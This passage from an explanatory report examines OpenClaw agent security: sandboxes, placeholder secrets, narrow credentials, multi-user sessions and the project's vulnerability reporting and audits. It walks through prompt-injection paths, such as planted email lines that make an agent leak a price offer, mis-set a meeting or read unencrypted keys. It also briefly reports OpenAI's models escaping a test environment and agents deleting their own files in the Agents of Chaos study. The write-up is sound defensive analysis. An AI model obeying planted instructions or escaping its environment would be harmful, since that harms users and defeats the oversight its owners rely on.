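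OpenClaw runs only its tools inside OpenShell, so OpenShell's rules don't cover messages the gateway sends. Files in the agent's working folder aren't fully protected either. In the default mode, OpenClaw copies the folder into the sandbox before each command and copies it back afterwards, so any damage the command does to those files also reaches the originals.

Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told reporters that the new platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Strict network rules might have done so, but The Straits Times reports no test of the claim, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was also supposed to be secure. The platform's other component, Sentry, isolates agents that behave suspiciously. It runs on NVIDIA's BlueField data-centre processors, so it is of little use to someone running an agent on a laptop.

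### Credentials the model cannot read

OpenClaw 2.0 also added a local Secret Store, where users can save a key as a protected value so that the agent receives only a placeholder. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes an optional proxy that replaces the placeholder with the real key when a command contacts the service the key belongs to. If the planted line makes the agent send its calendar key to the outsider, the outsider gets a useless placeholder. But the agent can still use the calendar, so the line could make it cancel the meeting instead.

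OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the store on disk, as the press reported and the release notes confirm. The current documentation describes a database file that only the user's account on the computer can open. By default, the agent's commands run under that same account, so a planted command could read the file and bypass the placeholders. *Protecting secrets*, a UT Austin lecture, gives the general rule that every permitted tool call can use an unencrypted secret in the agent's workspace.

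Before 2.0, the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* recommended storing credentials in the operating system's keychain, which encrypts them. That would protect the keys if someone copied the credentials file from a backup, but it might not stop a hostile command. The gateway has to fetch keys while the user is away, and another program in the same account might be able to fetch them too. A sandbox that hides the file is a better defence against the agent.

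The sandbox and the placeholders don't work well together. According to the release notes, the proxy doesn't cover commands in containers, so a skill in a Docker sandbox may need the real key. A planted command in the same container could then read that key.

### Permissions that leave out sending

A narrower credential limits what the agent can do with an account. If the agent's mail credential allows reading but not sending, the mail service will reject an attempt to forward the price offer, whatever the model outputs. The agent may still be able to share the offer through the calendar by putting it in an event description and inviting the outsider.

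Services don't always offer the permission a user wants. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, has a Gmail tool that reads messages and writes drafts but never sends them. Gmail's standard permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so a tool like this has to block sending in its own code. If the agent can also run shell commands and read the file containing the tool's token, it may be able to send mail without the tool.

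Another approach is to divide the work among agents with different permissions. In *Triage Gmail with subagents*, Poehnelt gives the agent that analyses incoming mail only three commands, for reading messages and looking up how the mail program works. A second agent can change labels.

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends an even more restricted reader. The reader opens each email in a separate sandbox, and its only tool reports the status of the session. It can summarise the client's message but can't browse the web, run a command or open the user's files. As with context isolation, the outsider's line could still put a false time in the summary.

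Users have to set up this reader themselves. Otherwise, OpenClaw's built-in Gmail feature passes each new email to the default agent, which can use any tools it has. OpenClaw's agents can also message one another by default, so the instructions recommend blocking or limiting this for the reader. They also suggest testing the setup by sending an email that contains a harmless instruction and checking that the reader only summarises it.

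### Colleagues who share one agent

OpenClaw 2.0 lets several people work in the same session. An owner or administrator decides whether each colleague may read it, suggest changes or take part directly. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the developers do not consider these controls a security boundary. OpenClaw's documentation page *Multi-user mode* also calls session ownership and visibility "usability features, not security boundaries", and warns that anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything the agent can do.

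By default, an agent outside a sandbox can search every session on its gateway, including other people's. If the user's session contains the client's price offer, a colleague with a separate session on the same gateway could ask their agent for the offer. An attacker could also plant a request for it in an email that the colleague's agent reads. An administrator can restrict these searches to an agent's own sessions.

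That setting helps colleagues who trust each other but want some privacy. For people who don't trust each other, OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* recommends separate gateways. An experimental tool, `openclaw fleet`, can give each group its own container, credentials and network.

### A second Google account

One OpenClaw user, who was managing a wedding and the construction of a house, took a simpler approach to limiting the agent by creating a second Google account for it and sharing only the relevant Drive folders with that account. The user gives the agent plans and invoices by forwarding them in Telegram or labeling an email "Home", and deliberately kept this step manual so that the agent would process fewer messages from strangers.

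Google enforces the folder limit, so a planted instruction can't make the agent open a folder that nobody has shared with its account. The email limit may be weaker, because if the agent's credential covers the whole mailbox, only its instructions restrict it to labelled messages. The user's rule to archive old files and never delete them is also only an instruction.

The user also keeps a personal Apple ID off the agent's machine, because a device signed in to it could remotely lock or erase the user's other devices. This ruled out Apple Notes, so the user pays for another notes service that syncs without an Apple ID.

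For the client meeting, a user could share a work calendar with the agent's account and forward the email thread. The agent would change the entry and write to the client from its own address. It couldn't forward the price offer unless the offer was in the thread or a shared folder. The client would see that the message came from an assistant's address and might question anything odd. But the user could easily forward the thread without noticing the planted line, which could still lead the agent to give the client a false time.

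### What each limit costs

Every limit that stops an attack also prevents some useful work:

| Limit | Harm it stops in the client example | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without a network | A planted command steals files | Install software that a skill needs |
| List of permitted destinations | The price offer leaves in a web address | Check the client's new office address on an unlisted site |
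| Mail credential that cannot send | The agent emails the offer to the outsider | Tell the client about the new time |
| Separate account | The agent finds private files that nobody shared | Notice a relevant email that the user didn't forward |

Users can remove a limit whenever it gets in the way, but this brings back the risk. Someone who connects the sandbox to the internet to install one package may forget to disconnect it. A temporary exception or a custom container with the package already installed would be safer, though preparing the container takes some technical skill.

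For the client meeting, the agent could reasonably have its own account, access to one shared calendar, and permission to draft emails but not send them. It can find the free hour, move the entry and write the message. The user still has to forward the thread and press send, two of the small jobs the agent was supposed to take over.

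## How OpenClaw's flaws are found, reported and fixed

Sandboxes, allowlists and login checks can have bugs too. OpenClaw's users depend on other people to find those bugs and on the maintainers to fix them. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw site that the project received 1,309 private security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers published 535 as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid.

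### From the finder to the user's computer

One of the real flaws was in OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, the chat service in Nextcloud's office suite. Each Nextcloud user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change. OpenClaw accepted a match on either when it checked the allowlist of people who may instruct the agent. If the owner had allowed "alice", anyone else on the server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

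AISLE, a company whose AI system searches software for flaws, reported this one. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* sets out what a report needs, and a typical one goes through these stages:

1. The finder confirms the flaw on a current version and searches earlier advisories for duplicates.
2. The finder reports it privately on GitHub or by email, with the exact lines of code, steps to reproduce the flaw, proof of harm and advice on a fix.
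3. A maintainer reproduces the flaw and checks whether it crosses a boundary that the policy recognises. This one does, because it lets in someone the owner didn't choose.
4. Someone writes a patch, and the maintainers review it.
5. The project releases a version that contains the patch.
6. The maintainers publish the advisory, and public databases copy it. Another organisation may assign a CVE number. VulnCheck supplied the record in GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026), for example, which links to OpenClaw's advisory and patch.
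7. The user installs the new version.

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the Nextcloud patch only removed code, deleting the comparison with the display name and keeping the one with the permanent ID. The Telegram connection had a similar fault, and one of the project's automated tests had checked that a username was enough to get in. The developers reversed the test, which now checks that OpenClaw blocks messages from senders identified only by username.

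Because the code is public, an attacker can study a patch to work out what flaw it fixes, perhaps before the advisory appears. The maintainers can't prevent this, but they can keep the time between patch and release short.

### What the policy counts as a flaw

The policy treats everyone who can log in to a gateway as trusted. An attack counts as a flaw only if it gets past a boundary such as the login, the rules on tools, the sandbox or the approval of commands.

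| What the report shows | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A web page persuades the model to run a command that the owner's settings allow | No |
| A command gets past the allowlist or out of the sandbox | Yes |
| A plugin that the owner installed reads private files | No |
| A plugin loads without the required authentication | Yes |
| Someone with access to the agent's memory files plants an instruction there | No |
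| One operator reads another's sessions on a shared gateway | No |

An older version of the policy excluded all prompt injection attacks. The later one excludes them only if they don't cross a boundary. HiddenLayer's attack, in which a web page got the agent to run a script, would probably still be excluded, because OpenClaw's default settings let it run the command without a sandbox or an approval prompt. The script's additions to HEARTBEAT.md would probably be excluded too, because the policy treats the agent's workspace files as trusted.

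OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a case where manipulation of the model does count as a vulnerability. OpenClaw had a guard to stop the model from changing certain saved settings, but it let some of those changes through. Although only the owner's sessions could reach the vulnerable function, the advisory rates the flaw as high severity because the model is untrusted under OpenClaw's policy and the guard was the boundary between the model and the owner's settings.

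There is a good argument for excluding reports that show only prompt injection. The maintainers don't make the models, and no patch to OpenClaw can stop a model from treating a false sentence as true. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, researchers could file a new report for each wording that worked.

However, some injections succeed partly because of how the harness works. OpenClaw doesn't require approval before the agent edits its own standing instructions, though HiddenLayer's researchers recommended it. The policy treats the missing approval as a design choice, so it gets no advisory, severity score or CVE number. A user who installs every security update still has this weakness.

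Steinberger uses the same trust model to answer *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers got OpenClaw agents to reveal private email and delete their own files. In the post, Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as OpenClaw's default behavior. This is only partly fair, because OpenClaw also runs without a sandbox or approval prompts by default, so many ordinary users have some of the same settings.

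### Sorting reports that software wrote

Steinberger recalls that each security report used to interrupt all other work, which was annoying at five reports a year but unworkable at 15 a day. Reports averaged about 12 a day from January to April.

Reports marked "critical" were the least reliable. The maintainers closed 95 of 109 (87 percent) as invalid, compared with 54 percent of other reports. Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things."

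AI tools have made it easy to write a report that sounds technical, but a maintainer still has to read it and try to reproduce the problem. The project behind the data-transfer program curl stopped paying for reports in January after receiving many that described nothing exploitable. OpenClaw has never had the budget for a bounty, so payment can't be the main motive for reporting flaws there. Steinberger thinks researchers want the credit and calls each CVE against the project a "career trophy".

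The policy gives low priority to reports without reproduction steps, proof of harm or advice on a fix. This saves the maintainers time, but a user who can't program may notice a real problem and struggle to supply all three. Steinberger is more lenient in his post, where he prefers a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" to a polished one without substance.

A written policy can also stop bad reports before anyone sends them. *not a security issue* (2026) describes AI scanners that read curl's list of things that are not vulnerabilities and applied it to their own findings. One scanner made curl crash with a 150,000-line settings file but filed this as an ordinary bug, because an attacker would already need control of the user's settings. The list worked well because it gave a reason for each exclusion, and the scanner could apply those reasons to new cases.

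OpenClaw's policy could filter reports in the same way, since it also lists common false alarms and often explains them. But a scanner that followed the policy would drop findings like HiddenLayer's too, including problems that a change to the harness could prevent. And people could still submit a model's output without reading it.

Another approach is to have experts check findings before maintainers see them. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a faster alternative from Anthropic, a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. This could suit a project with people to check the reports, but for OpenClaw it would add to the work the maintainers most want to reduce.

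### Code from thousands of strangers

The maintainers also have to review code from strangers, any of which could introduce a new flaw. In mid-February, OpenClaw had 3,400 open pull requests, or proposed code changes, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. By August 26, GitHub listed more than 80,000 commits to the project, or roughly 290 a day since November, far more than a small team could read closely.

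Steinberger calls the submissions "prompt requests", because many contributors have an AI agent write the code. Some people opened hundreds at once with automated systems that searched the project for things to fix. Others were users who didn't program and wanted to solve one problem. The maintainers didn't want to turn these people away, so they often finish or rewrite a promising change themselves.

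At first, the maintainers relied partly on badges that showed how many of a person's changes the project had accepted. Some people then copied other contributors' pull requests to earn credit and appear trustworthy. An attacker could also build a good record with harmless changes before submitting a malicious one, though GitHub's article doesn't report that anyone did this at OpenClaw.

The maintainers now give more weight to evidence about the change itself, such as screenshots, test results and the contributor's conversation with the agent. Steinberger says it doesn't matter who wrote the code as long as the contributor "actually thought about this feature". The conversation can show whether they did, but an AI system could invent a convincing one more easily than it could fake a test that the maintainers can run themselves.

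Maintainers increasingly use AI to review the code too. One of them, Val Alexander, uses GitHub Copilot to explain the changed files in every pull request from an AI. The project also uses CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for known kinds of mistakes, and Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that looks for flaws and suggests fixes. Automatic tests of whole agent tasks run on every pull request. These checks can cover far more code than people can, though a hostile pull request could mislead an AI reviewer.

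Releases used to depend on Steinberger alone. By the end of April, an OpenClaw Foundation employee shared the work, and each release needed a sign-off. The project also moved functions out of its core into plugins and made the core rely on fewer outside packages, so attackers have fewer packages they could take over to reach users.

### Help from GitHub's fund and OpenAI

OpenClaw took part in the fourth session of the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which trains maintainers in security and connects them with one another. Josh Lehman, an OpenClaw maintainer, said that agents can do almost anything but "you still have to know what to ask them to do", and that the programme had taught him this. The maintainers also valued meeting people from other projects with the same overwhelming workload. These are participants' impressions, published by the fund's organiser, and they don't show how many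 flaws the training prevented.

OpenAI pays for some of the project's use of AI models, provides Codex Security and has made commitments to help keep OpenClaw independent. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and NVIDIA provided engineering time. Even so, Steinberger wrote that most of the maintainers had other jobs.

### AISLE's 15 advisories

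AISLE used its AI system on OpenClaw for about two weeks in February. By the middle of the month, OpenClaw had published 73 advisories, and AISLE accounted for 15 of them, more than any other source. Of AISLE's 15, one was critical, nine were high severity and five were moderate.

The critical flaw was in an add-on for voice calls, which was supposed to accept calls only from numbers on the owner's list but also accepted calls with no caller ID. An anonymous caller could therefore speak to the agent and have it use its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings also concerned checks on who may reach the agent or what it may run.

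AISLE's results show that an AI system can quickly find serious flaws in a young project. Fort doesn't report how many false alarms the system produced or how much work AISLE's staff put into checking them, so the results don't show how efficient it is. Fort also points out that OpenClaw was only a few months old and few people had examined it, unlike curl and other programs AISLE had searched.

The GitHub account vincentkoc had the next most credits, with nine advisories. Vincent Koc told GitHub that he turned to security to get Steinberger's attention after Steinberger had ignored him. He evidently succeeded, since he is now chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation.

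### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw more broadly under Patch the Planet, a programme it had begun in June with other projects, including curl and Python. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers filed 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

The OpenClaw audit finished in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap, reports 24 confirmed flaws: 2 of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The team searched the code, helped by OpenAI's Codex, and people then reviewed the findings. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS, a long-term support release, fixed everything OpenClaw considered actionable.

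Several causes came up repeatedly:

- **Permissions got lost between steps.** If a colleague may only read the calendar, a helper agent working on that colleague's request needs the same limit. Some limits didn't carry over.
- **One thing had several internal names.** A rule that blocked a tool under one name might not block it under another.
- **OpenClaw checked one thing and used another.** Cyera's file races were an example of this, because the file could change after the check.
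- **Revoked access stayed live.** An owner might withdraw a permission while a long task was running, and the task could continue to use it.

Several changes in OpenClaw 2026.8.1 match these causes, though the release notes don't identify which ones came from the audit. Delegated work now keeps the restrictions it started with, and banning a tool blocks it under all of its names. Removing a paired device, such as a lost phone, also ends its existing connection.

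Withdrawing a standing permission from a scheduled task takes effect only when the task next starts a command, so a command already running can apparently finish. This is fine for a short command but more of a concern for one that will spend an hour copying files.

Only 2 of the 24 flaws found in the audit were high severity, while 10 of the 15 that AISLE found were high or critical. OpenClaw had probably become harder to attack by the time of the audit, since researchers had already found many of the obvious mistakes. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much safer OpenClaw became, because the two teams used different methods and Trail of Bits' engineers reassess severity before they report a flaw.

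Patch the Planet's engineers also check findings against each project's threat model, so the audit probably left out prompt injection that crosses no security boundary. The absence of critical findings therefore doesn't mean that OpenClaw can safely read a stranger's email.

### Two studies of reported flaws

Academic researchers have looked for patterns in flaws that others had reported. Suwansathit and colleagues first published their analysis in March, and the April version covers 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15. They sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw each flaw affected and the stage of an attack it would help with. They also compared the code before and after selected patches.

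The gateway accounted for 121 advisories, the connections to chat services for 119 and the command allowlist for 77. In a smaller set from February, the researchers found 13 advisories with the same cause as the Nextcloud flaw. Developers had written each chat connection separately, and many had relied on a name that users could change. No single advisory could have revealed this pattern, and 13 separate patches don't stop someone from making the same mistake in the next connection. The researchers recommend one shared identity check for all chat connections.

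Fort's list of credits attributes only 15 of the first 73 advisories to the largest contributor and the rest to many different people. This contradicts the paper's description of them as a coordinated audit.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, also used informal reports. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and had two AI models pick out those about security. Both models selected 1,218 posts, and people reviewed these and kept 162. The researchers also read 358 issues labelled as security on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180.

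They then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Two people made each decision separately, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. Problems with access control made up 35.3 percent, exposure of sensitive data 18.4 percent and injection 16.7 percent.

Each of the 521 instances is a mention of a security problem, so the total isn't a count of distinct, confirmed flaws. One Reddit post could describe an exposed gateway, unencrypted passwords and missing logs, and the researchers counted each separately. Reddit posts had about two instances each, and GitHub issues had about one. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could exploit any of the reported problems. Some posts also seem to repeat the news, such as one about more than 900 exposed gateways, so the same event may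 be counted several times.

The study may also have missed many relevant posts. To check the filter, the researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. With a sample of that size, about 1.5 percent of the rejected posts could still be relevant. If both models rejected 20,000 posts, the study could have missed as many as 300 relevant ones, more than it kept. Akhond and colleagues rightly describe their counts as lower bounds.

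The two studies give different impressions of prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3 percent, concern text that goes into the model's input. In the study of Reddit and GitHub, injection accounts for 16.7 percent, though that category also includes ordinary failures to check input. OpenClaw's policy probably explains part of the gap, because prompt injection alone doesn't qualify for an advisory. Anyone who judged OpenClaw's risks from its advisories would underestimate the risk of prompt injection.

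### Why the number of advisories rose

The advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' study came at an uneven rate:

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

More people were probably looking for flaws in mid-February, because OpenClaw was attracting a great deal of attention and Steinberger had just announced his move to OpenAI. The maintainers may also have cleared a backlog. The code itself probably did not become three times worse and then recover. After February, the daily rate fell by more than half, although the code kept growing.

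More advisories can also reflect more honest disclosure. A company could fix a flaw without telling anyone, and its product would then look safer than OpenClaw. But more advisories can also mean more flaws, because changing code quickly creates new ones, and OpenClaw has a high number of commits. The total alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

Repeating the same review on a later version would be more informative. A stronger AI model might find more flaws even if the code hadn't become worse, but the reviewers could correct for this by also running the new model on the old version. If it found 40 flaws in the August version and 10 in one from a year later, that would be good evidence of improvement.

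### Who benefits from the figures

Many of the people who supply these figures have a stake in them. AISLE, for example, sells security work and used its 15 advisories to advertise its system, so it has reason to emphasise how many flaws it found and how severe they were. However, anyone can check the advisories and patches.

OpenAI employs Steinberger, supports OpenClaw, runs Patch the Planet and makes Codex, which the auditors used. A good result makes both OpenClaw and Codex look better. This is a reason to ask what the auditors may have left out, but not to doubt the 24 findings, since a sponsor that wanted to flatter OpenClaw would hardly invent flaws. A full report with the version, the parts examined and the rejected findings would let outsiders judge whether anything important is missing.

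The maintainers also decide which reports about their own software are invalid. Their examples sound convincing, but outsiders can't read the 746 closed reports. The project could let independent reviewers examine a random sample of 100. If the reviewers agreed with 95 of the decisions, the figure of 746 would be much more credible, and the other five might be real flaws that still need a fix.

### Fixes that users don't install

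A patch protects only the people who install it. From January to April, OpenClaw published almost five advisories a day. At that rate, a person who updated once a month could be missing fixes for nearly 150 published flaws by the end of the month. Many of these would concern chat services or add-ons the person didn't use, but the advisories are public, so an attacker can look up the flaws that do affect them.

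Some users have reasons to delay updating. Steinberger admits that the hardening took features away from ordinary users, and that the maintainers accepted some regressions, meaning that things that used to work stopped working. The Telegram patch could have locked out people whom owners had allowed by username, so the developers added a repair command that looks up each person's permanent number and adds it to the allowlist. The long-term support release lets cautious users get the audit's fixes without moving to 2026.8.1.

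Installing an update doesn't always switch on its protections. Version 2026.8.1 lets the owner choose how much each session may do, from read-only to full access. Sessions created before the update keep their old permissions, so an owner who wants tighter limits has to set them for each one.
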